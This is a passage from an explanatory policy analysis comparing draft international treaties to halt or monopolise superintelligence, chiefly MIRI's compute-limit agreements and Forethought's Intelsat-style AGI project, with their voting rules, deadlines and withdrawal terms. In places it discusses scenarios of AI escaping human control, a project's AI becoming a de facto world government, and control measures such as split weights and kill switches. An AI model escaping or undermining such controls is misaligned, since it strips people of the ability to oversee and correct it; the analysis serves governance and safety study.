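Tegmark's comparison works as a defence of a petition, which can show that many people share a concern before anyone drafts a law. It is a weaker defence of the exit conditions. A ban on child labour can begin with a rough definition and never need to end, but this ban is supposed to end when its conditions are met, so somebody eventually has to define them. Ball's worry about research is easier to answer. Aguirre's caps would let researchers work freely on smaller systems, subject to the licensing rules, whereas the statement has no threshold for where the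 ban begins.

Thezvi doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. That standard makes the ban easier to end, but scientists have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should accept. The public would have to decide that, which is a good reason to keep the second condition separate from the first.

### If support disappears again

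The statement has no rule for what happens if either condition stops being true. The natural reading is that both must hold when governments lift the ban, so an earlier consensus that had since collapsed would not count. Once the ban is lifted, the statement has no provision for restoring it, even if scientists discovered a serious flaw or the public turned against the technology.

Governments could pass a new ban, but it might come too late. Aguirre warns that once developers have built a powerful system at great cost, they will be under enormous pressure to use it, and that a system already in wide use is extremely hard to withdraw. It would be safer to lift the limit in small steps that governments can reverse. Aguirre's adjustable caps allow this, but the statement does not mention it.

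Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an American bill from September 2026, avoids the problem by naming no condition for lifting its proposed ban on superintelligence. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describes the ban as permanent. The bill would also pause other advanced AI, but only until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Its ban starts at a much lower level of capability than Aguirre's gate to superintelligence, because it covers systems that merely match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. If somebody built such a system anyway, the agency would supervise its destruction.

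## Late 2025: MIRI's draft agreements, unlimited in duration but meant to be lifted

MIRI, the institute where Barnett works, published two full treaty texts against superintelligence in late 2025. Each is unlimited in duration, although MIRI's researchers expect governments to lift the ban once developers can build superintelligence safely. The two texts share most of their wording, but they give the power to end the ban to very different groups of states.

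*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an international agency in which every member state has a vote. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a version that would put the United States and China in charge. It is Appendix A of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The book treaty's drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law and that their numbers are guesses, so its overall design is better evidence of what they want than any single phrase.

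### The limits

Both texts ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the limit Miotti and Wasil chose in 2023. The same limit was much stricter by 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train V3. They do not expect models of that size to be dangerous with 2025 methods, but they want a margin in case methods improve.

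Developers must report any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance and let inspectors monitor it. They need no permission for runs below 10^22 FLOP. People may keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that already exceeded the limit in mid-2025, but nobody may train those models further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

Governments would enforce these limits by moving every cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent in other AI chips, into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

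Neither text exempts a named project, so the ban above 10^24 FLOP is a moratorium that gives no one exclusivity. Below that limit, however, Article I reserves supervised AI work for members, along with the chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. This exclusivity has no end date, though a country can escape it by joining the agreement.

### How governments could end or loosen the book treaty

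Under Article XV, the book treaty has unlimited duration. Its members would meet in Geneva every three years to review whether it is working. These conferences don't have to decide whether the ban should continue, so it would stay in force if the members reached no conclusion.

Lifting the ban on superintelligence itself would require an amendment to Article I. Any member may propose one, but a third of the members must support considering it, and it takes effect only when every member has accepted it. If the agency's Executive Council recommends the amendment, a quicker procedure applies, and the amendment passes unless a member rejects it within ninety days. One state can block the change under either procedure, but under the quicker one it has to object openly instead of just never replying.

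The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties. If the book treaty attracted as many, any one of their governments could keep the restrictions in place by withholding its consent. It might believe that superintelligence was still too dangerous, or it might want something in return for agreeing.

The compute threshold is much easier to change. The Executive Council has fifteen members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten states that serve two-year terms. None of them has a veto. The Director-General, who heads the agency's staff, proposes a new threshold, and if the Council doesn't reach a consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six states could raise the threshold for everyone, even if the United States and China both objected. The Director-General can also change the threshold alone when waiting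 would create a security risk, but that change expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

The agency may let particular activities, such as safety testing or medical technology, exceed the limit under supervision if two-thirds of the Council agrees. If all fifteen members vote, exempting a single medical project takes ten votes, but raising the limit for everyone takes only eight. The drafters don't explain why the smaller step needs more votes, and the difference may be an oversight.

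The Council could not use this power to permit superintelligence. Article I would still forbid work that materially advances toward it, and any fundamental change to an article's purpose needs an amendment. Doubling the threshold after tests showed that slightly larger models were harmless would presumably count as a technical change, but multiplying it by ten thousand presumably would not. The draft has no rule for the cases in between, and the Council would help settle any dispute about whether its own vote to raise the threshold had gone too far.

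### What changes in the US–China agreement

Scher and colleagues replace this Council with one that begins with only the United States and China and can admit other members later. They reason that these two governments lead the world in AI, and that an agreement can adapt faster if fewer parties have to approve each change.

| Question | Book treaty | US–China agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change a threshold? | A majority of Council members voting | A technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes the change |
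| Who can exempt a project from the limit? | Two-thirds of the Council | The technical body, with the same vetoes |
| Who can amend the main text? | All members together | The United States and China together |
| What happens at the three-yearly review? | All members meet | The Council invites all members |
| What if nobody answers a request to train between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP? | The developer may begin after thirty days, unless the agency asks for more time | The developer must wait for written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector |

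If the Council later admits more states, each of them gets a veto too.

This makes a large difference to a developer in France, which has a permanent seat on the Council under the book treaty and can block any amendment. Under the US–China agreement, France can only recommend amendments, which the Council may ignore. The US and China could lift the ban, narrow it or reserve advanced AI for a project of their own without France's consent.

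Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. This protection holds as long as the two governments disagree. But both also lead in AI, and if both decided they would gain from relaxing the limits, no other member could stop them.

The same rule makes the limits hard to tighten. If better methods make a run of 10^24 FLOP dangerous, the Director-General can lower the threshold for thirty days, but it then returns to 10^24 unless both governments approve the change. If they don't, developers can keep learning to build more capable systems below that threshold.

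The report's conference version, published in July 2026, refers readers to the full report for the appendices. It includes the authors' conditions for lifting the ban but omits the article on duration, so someone who reads only this version won't learn that the agreement is formally unlimited. Its introduction presents the agreement as a practical form of the prohibition in the October 2025 statement.

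### The conditions for lifting the ban

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions when:

- researchers in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have a "years-long track record" of solving its problems
- there is an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls exist on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
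- a "globally-monitored AI development project" exists and is proceeding with due caution.

World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment, the concentration of power and instability between states first.

The authors leave the details open to debate. None of the agreement's fifteen articles makes the four conditions binding, so the United States and China could keep the ban even if all four were met, or lift it even if none were. The book treaty's preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", which implies that conditions could change, but the treaty does not describe what conditions would be good enough.

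Ten years of successful alignment research during the ban would be encouraging, but it would not show that the same methods work on a superintelligence. Researchers could work only with existing models and with new ones below the limit. Scher and colleagues themselves expect much harder problems to appear in more capable systems, at a point where people could not recover from a failure.

The ban might also end for a reason unrelated to safety. The authors foresee that leaders may come to fear a secret project in another country, and would then have to weigh the risk that it succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

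### A joint project after the ban

Scher and colleagues list a joint global project, citing MAGIC, among the alternatives to their plan. They reject it for now because nobody, including an international body, knows how to align advanced AI. But their conditions for lifting the ban include a monitored project, so they seem willing to accept one once alignment research has matured. MIRI's halt could therefore end in the kind of monopoly that MAGIC would have had from the start.

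The authors describe this project in less than a sentence. "Globally-monitored" means that the rest of the world can watch it, but doesn't specify who would own it. The phrase could describe a laboratory run by a hundred states or an American company with foreign inspectors in the building. It also doesn't specify whether governments would lift the limits for all developers once the project is running, which would make it one developer among many, or only for the project, which would give it a monopoly. The authors do not say how long a monopoly would last.

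A monopoly seems more likely, at least at first, though this is an inference. The project must exist before the restrictions end, so it would presumably start under an exemption while the ban still applied to everyone else. The agreement allows for this, because the technical body can authorise supervised runs above 10^24 FLOP if neither government vetoes them. The two governments would have to amend Article I before the project could build superintelligence, and they could write the amendment to cover that project alone. They would have little reason to let everyone start at the same time after years of treating unsupervised development as a threat to every country.

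MIRI's texts need more than one label. Above 10^24 FLOP, they set an open-ended ban and give no one exclusivity. Below that limit, members have open-ended exclusivity. The texts don't state how long the later project's monopoly would last, if it has one.

### Why decades and not five years

The authors say that the halt could last for decades, but they don't give a specific length. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want the option of a much longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. Governments can end a long halt early if researchers solve alignment in, say, three years. But if it takes thirty, a five-year agreement will expire with the problem unsolved, and governments will have to negotiate a new one while companies prepare to resume. Even if alignment turned out to be easy, the authors expect leaders would want years to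 deal with misuse, mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

This argument depends on a long halt being easy to shorten. That might be true under the US–China agreement, since only two governments have to agree. Starting with a long halt is a bigger commitment under the book treaty, because one reluctant member can keep the ban in place.

A long halt also has drawbacks that a short one mostly avoids. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would go without some beneficial AI, and that governments could abuse their new powers to monitor computers and track researchers. They reply that the current race is a greater threat to freedom, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a strong reason to prefer a halt to a race, but it is less useful for choosing between a five-year halt and a thirty-year one, because a government could prevent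 the race for five years without keeping its surveillance powers for thirty.

Scher and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to rely on AI systems to do the alignment research, which some people think would make a short halt enough. OpenAI set up a team to automate this research but later disbanded it, and Anthropic has a team with a similar aim. Scher and colleagues accept that the idea might work if companies were far more cautious than they are today. But the first human-level systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would have a better chance but be more dangerous to build. People could also use the early systems only if they were already aligned, or if it were possible to get useful work out of untrusted systems.

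The agreement would prevent anyone from finding out whether automated alignment works, because it is meant to stop progress before AI can automate AI research. Someone who believes in automated alignment could fairly object that the ban forbids the tool most likely to end the ban. How much this matters depends on when the halt begins, since existing models would stay in use. In August 2025, the agreement's authors judged that the models available then were not obviously capable of advancing superintelligence research much. A later halt would leave researchers with more capable models, which could help with both alignment and forbidden research.

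### What a country gives up by leaving

The withdrawal rules are nearly the same in both texts. A member may leave on the same grounds as in Miotti and Wasil's draft, a threat to its supreme interests, but it must give twelve months' notice instead of six. During that year it must hand over or disable its equipment for making advanced chips and every chip cluster above the size limit, a category that includes "every supercomputer". After leaving, the country would still face sanctions, sabotage or military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence.

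Under MIRI's terms, a state that withdraws loses the AI infrastructure it could keep as a member and gains no right to build, whereas most treaties leave a withdrawing state free to do what they forbade. Scher and colleagues say MIRI's requirements go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties, and justify them by the danger that one country's withdrawal would restart the race.

One early reader called the terms "undercooked" and asked why any superpower would give a body power it could never take back. The reader noted that the Soviet Union had not accepted the Baruch Plan, and doubted that an American president could persuade the politicians and business leaders who support him to accept this plan.

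One of the drafters replied that they had little confidence in the exact terms and expected governments to negotiate them at length. The agreement assumes that leaders already fear superintelligence. In that case, a country that joins can run existing AI models on its own chips, while a country that stays out either gets no chips or risks having other governments disrupt its work. Leaving would therefore be unattractive.

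The reply works well for most countries, which depend on others for chips and could not resist joint pressure from the United States and China. It works less well for those two founders. If the United States gave notice, it would remain on the Council for twelve months, and because the voting rules don't remove a departing member's veto, it could block decisions about where its own chips should go. After that, only China and the remaining members could enforce the rules against the United States, which has nuclear weapons.

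Scher and colleagues know that penalties may not be enough. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chip clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. They left these out of the draft to keep deterrence to a minimum. Without such a measure, either power could end the agreement by leaving, as the United States did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

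### Why the halt depends on restricting research

Even if every member stayed, better methods would weaken the limit on training runs, as they would under MAGIC and *A Narrow Path*. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP when the treaty starts would take 10^22 FLOP, the level at which developers no longer have to report anything, after about 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3).

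A developer willing to cheat would benefit much sooner. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, the most anyone may keep outside a monitored facility, would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP and about a week to reach 10^22. After one year of threefold gains, the same cluster could match the original 10^24 FLOP model in eight months. After three years, it would need less than four weeks.

Governments could respond by cutting the size limit for unmonitored clusters to a third each year, but the limit would then fall from 16 chips to one in two and a half years. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most consumer PCs, so inspectors would have to start checking home computers about a year or two later. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

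Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. Some future approach to AI might need few chips from the start, and a limit based on computation would then be of little use.

Both texts restrict research as well as training. The book treaty covers any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that makes them more capable or more efficient, and research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The US–China agreement is narrower. Its restrictions on training methods cover those that would "significantly" increase abilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed, as well as methods for evading the limits.

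The narrower wording is easier to defend politically, but it may let steady progress through. Twenty-three improvements of 5 percent each, none of them dramatic, multiply to a threefold gain. The agreement partly makes up for this by limiting runs above 10^22 FLOP to a list of approved techniques, so a developer could not legally combine new tricks in a medium-sized model. Smaller runs are exempt, so researchers could keep finding improvements there.

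### Newer estimates of the rate

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the study's more exact estimate that the computation needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If it halves every 8.4 months, the fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP takes nearly 4.7 years. At the ends of the interval, it takes 2.5 and 7.9 years.

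Most later estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which put many tests of AI ability on one scale, found rates higher than earlier work but broadly consistent with it, with its main method giving about sixfold a year. In December 2025, a month after the draft agreement came out, Scher found rates of 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how he combined the data. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he expects about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these studies and estimates tenfold, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. It also discusses a lower estimate of 2.23-fold, from experiments that compared old and new model designs.

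| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Time from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments discussed by Epoch AI | 2.23-fold | 5.7 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 years |
| MIRI, expected rate | 20-fold | 1.5 years |
| MIRI, highest rate | 60-fold | 1.1 years |

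The fastest rates probably overstate what would happen during a halt. They measure how quickly developers catch up with abilities that somebody has already reached, sometimes through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. In one early example, a distilled model kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with only 3 percent of its training computation. Distillation could spread the abilities of existing models to smaller clusters, but Epoch AI notes that it doesn't take developers beyond the best model they already have. If larger models were banned, developers would eventually run out of new abilities to copy.

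Progress may also depend on growing training runs. In experiments that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer was 6.3 times more efficient than an older design at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. If many improvements work this way, part of the measured progress came from using them at ever larger scales, and a cap would remove that part. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, however, so applying their results to frontier models requires much extrapolation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which abilities stop improving once computation stops growing. But it suggests that researchers with a fixed amount of computation might get better at using small runs, as university laboratories already do.

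Nobody has measured progress under a cap, because there has never been one. A range of about two to six years for the fall to 10^22 FLOP seems reasonable, but even six years is far shorter than the decades Scher and colleagues have in mind. Their halt would therefore depend more on the research ban than on the training limit.

That ban would be the harder of the two to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, few enough for officials to interview them regularly and notice if some disappeared into a secret project. Barnett, who helped write the agreement, warned in 2026 that governments may refuse to open classified research programmes to inspectors. He also thinks restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. Governments would then have to monitor how people use existing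 models as well as how they train new ones, which he thinks might be too difficult.

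## 2025 to 2026: an Intelsat for AGI, with an interim treaty and a deadline

Forethought would start with a joint project, whereas MIRI's researchers would halt the most advanced work first and might accept a joint project later. Forethought published a study of Intelsat as a model for AGI in March 2025, and in January 2026 a note that includes a draft treaty in plain English. Under the draft, members would run the project on temporary terms and agree on permanent ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. None of the treaty texts from MAGIC to MIRI had contained such a deadline. However, the deadline is for reaching a new agreement, which could keep the monopoly.

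Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says that most of this work is part of a line of research the group does not plan to continue. It also says that many of the specifics are probably wrong. Any clause missing from the draft may therefore have been left out by accident.

### A promise made from a shrinking lead

Intelsat's members postponed their hardest disagreements by signing a temporary agreement first. According to Forethought, both sides accepted this because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to fade. The Europeans could expect a stronger bargaining position later, while the American negotiators tried to make the temporary agreement last as long as they could.

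The Americans could accept less influence over later votes because Intelsat had already made the decision they cared about most. It had chosen the design they wanted, satellites that stay above one spot on the ground. These need simpler ground stations and would therefore suit poorer countries.

The bargain might work for AGI if the leading country's advantage will also fade. Forethought concedes that the United States may refuse the bargain if its lead is going to grow. A growing lead is a real possibility, because the first country with AGI could use it to speed up its own research. The other members would then return to the negotiations weaker than when they signed, and the promise to renegotiate would have lost much of its value.

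America's allies now have more leverage over AI than they had over satellites, because the United States depends on chipmaking machines from ASML in the Netherlands and chips from TSMC in Taiwan. Forethought notes that this could change if the United States built its own chip industry, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. The allies' leverage is therefore probably greatest before AGI, but the draft treaty lets members postpone the permanent terms until after it.

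### Nine founders and a limit of 10^27 FLOP

The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of chips. Taiwan is at least as important to that supply, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. China, Taiwan (under the name "Chinese Taipei") and any company worth more than $1 trillion could join later as ordinary members.

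The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and, eventually, superintelligence. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, so that it had a big enough lead to slow down at dangerous moments.

Members would agree not to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP without the project's approval. They would also accept checks that the model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. This monopoly is narrower than MAGIC's, since a Japanese drug company, for example, could ask permission to train a very large chemistry model. In a companion note, Forethought argues that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous abilities, especially AI research, and promote helpful ones such as forecasting.

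The draft requires a two-thirds vote for a list of "major decisions" and a simple majority for everything else. Approving an outside training run and changing the 10^27 limit are not on the list. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, so it could presumably do either by itself. It could let one American company build above the limit while everyone else waited, or raise the limit so high that the monopoly no longer restricted anyone. However, the draft introduces its list with the word "include", so members might treat other decisions as major too.

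Countries outside the treaty have promised nothing, so the draft relies on rewards and penalties. A non-member is "in good standing" if it has not tried to train above the limit without permission and has not attacked any members. It then receives part of the profits, access to some of the project's models, and a commitment that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. If it loses its good standing, it also loses all AI-related trade. Only members may buy frontier chips, which would make it hard for most other countries to break the limit.

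### Five years after AGI, or 2045

Forethought lists five aims for an international project in rough order of importance. The first is political feasibility, the second is "at least a short-term monopoly", and the fifth is avoiding permanent decisions where possible. The draft calls the whole treaty interim to try to satisfy both the second and fifth aims. Definitive arrangements "will be made" within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is earlier.

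The table works out the deadline in three cases. The last column assumes that the treaty takes effect in 2028.

| When AGI arrives | Five years later | Deadline | Years from AGI to the deadline | Length of the interim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2035 | 2035 | 5 | 7 years |
| 2042 | 2047 | 2045 | 3 | 17 years |
| Not by 2045 | None | 2045 | None | 17 years |

Members get the full five years if AGI arrives before 2040 and less if it arrives later. If it arrives in late 2044, they may have only a few months.

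This fits poorly with the reason for waiting. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues for interim terms because nobody yet knows how to govern a world with AGI, and people will do better after more thought and with AI's help. In the second case they would have less time to learn, and in the third they would have to write permanent rules for a technology that still did not exist. The fixed date is still useful, because without it the interim terms could last forever if AGI never came or if nobody acknowledged that it had arrived.

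Five years could also be long enough for the monopoly to cover the whole period in which a monopoly matters. The note's author considers a scenario in which the economy doubles every year, which would make it 32 times larger by the deadline.

The word "made" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to when members agree on the text, when they sign it or when it takes effect. For the original Intelsat, the arrangement took effect 21 months after members agreed on the text.

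### Who starts the clock

The date of AGI depends on its definition, which Forethought changed between its two texts. In the 2025 text, AGI meant AI that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. The 2026 draft leaves out "cognitive" and adds a cost requirement, so AI must be able to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

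Read literally, the newer definition of AGI includes physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing. It would not be met until engineers had built capable, inexpensive robots, even if software had surpassed every scientist years earlier. The project might then have superintelligence for some time before the five-year period began. Forethought may not have intended this, but the author says the definition sets a much higher bar than some people use.

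If members disagree about whether AGI has arrived, an expert committee decides. The draft does not specify who appoints the experts or what evidence they must see. Choosing them is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States might be able to fill the committee on its own. The experts would also depend on the project for information, since it would know the most about what its systems could do.

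If the committee is slow to recognise AGI, the monopoly could last longer without any vote to extend it. For example, if AGI arrived in 2031 but the committee recognised it only in 2036, the deadline would move from 2036 to 2041. No finding about AGI can push the deadline past the fixed date of 2045, however.

The draft also counts the five years for agreeing on permanent terms from "the development of AGI", without requiring that the project develop it. If a Chinese laboratory outside the treaty developed AGI first, the five years would apparently still begin, although members would already have lost the monopoly that the terms were meant to govern.

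### If the deadline passes

The draft does not specify what happens if the deadline is missed. The original Intelsat agreement stayed in force until its replacement took effect, but Forethought left out that clause. It also left out the steps that led to the replacement, such as requiring a report by a fixed date and naming a government to call a conference.

One reading is that the temporary treaty continues, because the draft gives it no expiry date and a duty to make new arrangements doesn't cancel the old ones. Members would be in breach for failing to make those arrangements, but the limit of 10^27 FLOP would still bind them. The other reading is that an "interim" treaty loses its force once the interim period ends, and members could then train models of any size.

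The second reading sounds better for outsiders, but it could be worse for most of the founders. If the treaty lapsed, the voting rules that restrain the United States would lapse too, and half of the project's computing power would be on American territory. The draft makes the project the owner of its models but does not specify who would own them if the project ended.

Even if the deadline is met, the definitive treaty could end the monopoly, narrow it or renew it with no end date. Intelsat's founders allowed for renewal in Article IX of their agreement, which required the governing committee to consider whether the temporary arrangements "should be continued on a permanent basis". The AGI draft does not rule this out, and the phrase "at least a short-term monopoly" sets only a minimum duration.

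Forethought therefore proposes a phased plan, but does not state how long exclusivity would last in the final phase. If members keep their word, they will negotiate by 2045, but a company that wants to build above the limit would have no vote in that negotiation and no guarantee about its result.

### Who could prolong the interim

The members could move the deadline by amending the treaty, which takes two thirds of the votes. Votes depend on equity, and the draft divides the equity into four parts:

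- The United States has 52 percent.
- The other eight founders have 15 percent between them.
- Countries in good standing share 10 percent. Half of this is split equally among them, and half depends on population.
- Other members can buy the remaining 23 percent in stages.

The founders together have 67 percent, just over the 66.7 percent needed to postpone the deadline. They could do so against the wishes of every other shareholder, but only if they were almost unanimous. If the eight smaller founders held equal shares, each would have a little under 1.9 percent, and losing any one of them would leave the rest with 65.1 percent.

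That calculation assumes that all equity carries a vote, and the result changes a great deal if only voting equity counts. Companies can buy shares but cannot vote, and the draft does not explain how to count non-voting shares. The draft also leaves unclear whether countries in good standing can vote without joining, since it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

| Equity that counts | US share of the vote | Share of all nine founders |
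|---|---|---|
| All 100 percent | 52% | 67% |
| All but the 10 percent for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| All but the 23 percent for sale, if companies buy it all | 67.5% | 87% |
| Only the founders' equity | 77.6% | 100% |

In the third case, the United States has 52 votes out of 77 and can amend the treaty alone. For it to have that power, companies would have to buy at least 22 of the 23 percentage points. If countries in good standing could not vote either, 12 points would be enough. The United States might also have that power at the start, because nobody would own the shares for sale until the project sold them.

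In Forethought's summary of its plan, major decisions need the agreement of two thirds of the founders as well as two thirds of the votes. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so the United States could not amend the treaty without five other founders. The draft treaty omits the founder requirement. This looks like a mistake, but it removes the main protection against a member that holds more than half the equity.

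A reader of Forethought's note called the voting scheme a permanent world dictatorship by the five English-speaking founders. The 67 percent actually belongs to all nine founders, but the objection still applies to the nine. The founders would earn most of the profits, and the people with the strongest interest in ending the monopoly would be in countries that could not outvote the founders.

The United States might not need a formal extension of the deadline to keep its majority. If a definitive treaty needs the same two-thirds vote as an amendment, the United States can block it in every case in the table, because it always has more than a third of the votes. If the temporary terms continue by default, it could then keep its majority by rejecting each proposal. The founders' rule in the summary would not prevent this, since it makes change harder.

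Forethought's main argument for American membership is that the plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI" through a monopoly it largely controls. A government that joined for that reason would be reluctant to give up the monopoly on schedule.

The other members could threaten to leave, but the draft has no withdrawal clause, whereas the original Intelsat let any member leave on three months' notice. The Vienna Convention's default rule generally rules out withdrawal, so members of the AGI project would have to argue that states signing a temporary treaty don't mean to be bound by it forever. Even if they won that argument, they would have no frontier chips unless they could make their own.

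### When the project is stronger than its members

Treaty deadlines normally work because a state that ignores one has reason to fear the other states. Forethought describes a scenario where that might no longer be true, because the first project to build AGI becomes, in effect, a world government.

The argument begins with the developers' instructions to the AI, which must settle whose wishes it follows when its written principles are unclear. The obvious choice is the project's governing board. If AGI quickly improves itself into superintelligence, whoever controls the board controls a far more capable system than anyone else has. Forethought suggests that the project might automate more than 99 percent of the economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. It could still give power back by publishing its models or handing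 them to political leaders, but "that would be the project's choice".

How likely a project is to end up as a world government depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement continues and how little the project depends on outsiders. Forethought admits that nobody knows these things. It thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government could take it over. Other countries might restrain a single government by threatening war or withholding parts for chips. An international project would be harder to restrain, because its members would have more military power combined and might include the entire chip supply chain.

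Forethought nevertheless prefers an international project, because several democratic governments can check one another if one of them turns authoritarian. This makes a dictatorship less likely but does little for people outside the project, since the founders could govern themselves well and still agree to keep everyone else out.

Forethought proposes a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years. But the agreement would bind a government only if somebody could enforce it or the government chose to keep it. Forethought's 2025 study asked whether members could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive strategic advantage, and left the question for future research. A 2035 deadline doesn't answer that question, because the project might have the least to fear from its critics by then.

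Negotiating earlier, while governments could still affect the outcome, would avoid some of this problem. Another note in Forethought's series proposes that the United States pause frontier development for a month when AI reaches certain levels of ability, and invite other countries to draft treaties during the pause. A month is very little time, though, and Forethought doubts that the technical details and enforcement would work.

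### Split weights and kill switches

Forethought's note proposes two physical safeguards, split model weights and shared kill switches, to stop the United States from seizing the project after it creates AGI. Under the note's proposal, the project would encrypt the weights, if technically feasible, and give each founder a part. Forethought suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, which splits a secret so that a chosen number of holders must combine their parts to recover it. If any six of the nine founders could unlock the weights, five working together would learn nothing. The draft treaty includes neither safeguard, though it does put half the computing power outside the United States, on other founders' territory.

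Splitting the weights protects them best in storage. To run a model, the project has to decrypt it or use special hardware that keeps the weights hidden even during use. A government that took over a data centre while the model was running might be able to copy it, in which case the founders would lose their joint control without having handed over their parts.

Leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. Forethought doesn't specify whether one leader could use them alone. If one could, New Zealand could stop the whole project to win a trade dispute, but if all nine had to agree, the United States could block any use of them against it. Requiring some number of leaders in between would be more sensible.

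Forethought thinks the United States might reject shared switches altogether. A milder version would give each founder its own share of the chips and let it destroy only those. The United States would keep its half whatever the others did, so a takeover would leave it with less computing power but would not fail.

These safeguards could help enforce the deadline. If the United States refused to discuss permanent terms in 2035, four founders could withhold their parts of the weights, which would stop the other five from unlocking any newly encrypted model. They could also threaten to shut down the data centres, if the rules let four founders do this. That threat would be most convincing early on, because by 2035 their own hospitals and power grids might rely on the project's AI, and the United States might have used that AI to build weapons or computers that the switches do not reach.

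The draft treaty provides for limits on the principles that guide the AI, for example to prevent it from being loyal to one country or person. In theory, members could add a principle that the AI must respect the treaty's deadline. Forethought does not propose this, and members holding two thirds of the votes could change the principles anyway.

All of these measures address disputes among the founders. A country outside the founding group, such as Brazil or India, would hold neither a part of the weights nor a switch. If the nine founders agreed to miss the deadline together, none of the safeguards would stop them.

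The Forethought note's author has become less sure that the project is a good idea at all, and gives two reasons in a footnote. Automated AI research may speed up progress less than the author once thought, and ordinary commercial incentives may lead companies to solve alignment. Slower progress would keep rivals close enough to the project to hold it to its deadline, but it would also weaken the case for the monopoly, since the main benefit was the ability to pause during a sudden acceleration.

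### Bostrom's alternative

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a plan that does not depend on a monopoly. Companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host country, most likely the United States, would promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. This is close to how AI development already works. The first version appeared in July 2025, before Forethought's draft treaty, so Bostrom was responding to Forethought's earlier study of Intelsat.

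Wide ownership is meant to reduce the rivalry that a monopoly would prevent by law. A Chinese investor with a stake in an American AI company gains if the company succeeds, and politicians with shares have a personal reason to oppose seizing it. Bostrom admits that this is not enough at present to make America's rivals give up their own projects, but he thinks it might make them hurry less and could matter more if everyone came to see racing as extremely dangerous.

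Bostrom's plan has one version with many companies and another with a single company, and he does not choose between them. Competition should bring faster progress and lower prices if AGI is much like earlier technologies, but the safety case for a single developer is stronger if AGI could escape human control. For that second situation, Bostrom describes how a government could license one company, deny chips to its rivals and press other countries to ban competing projects.

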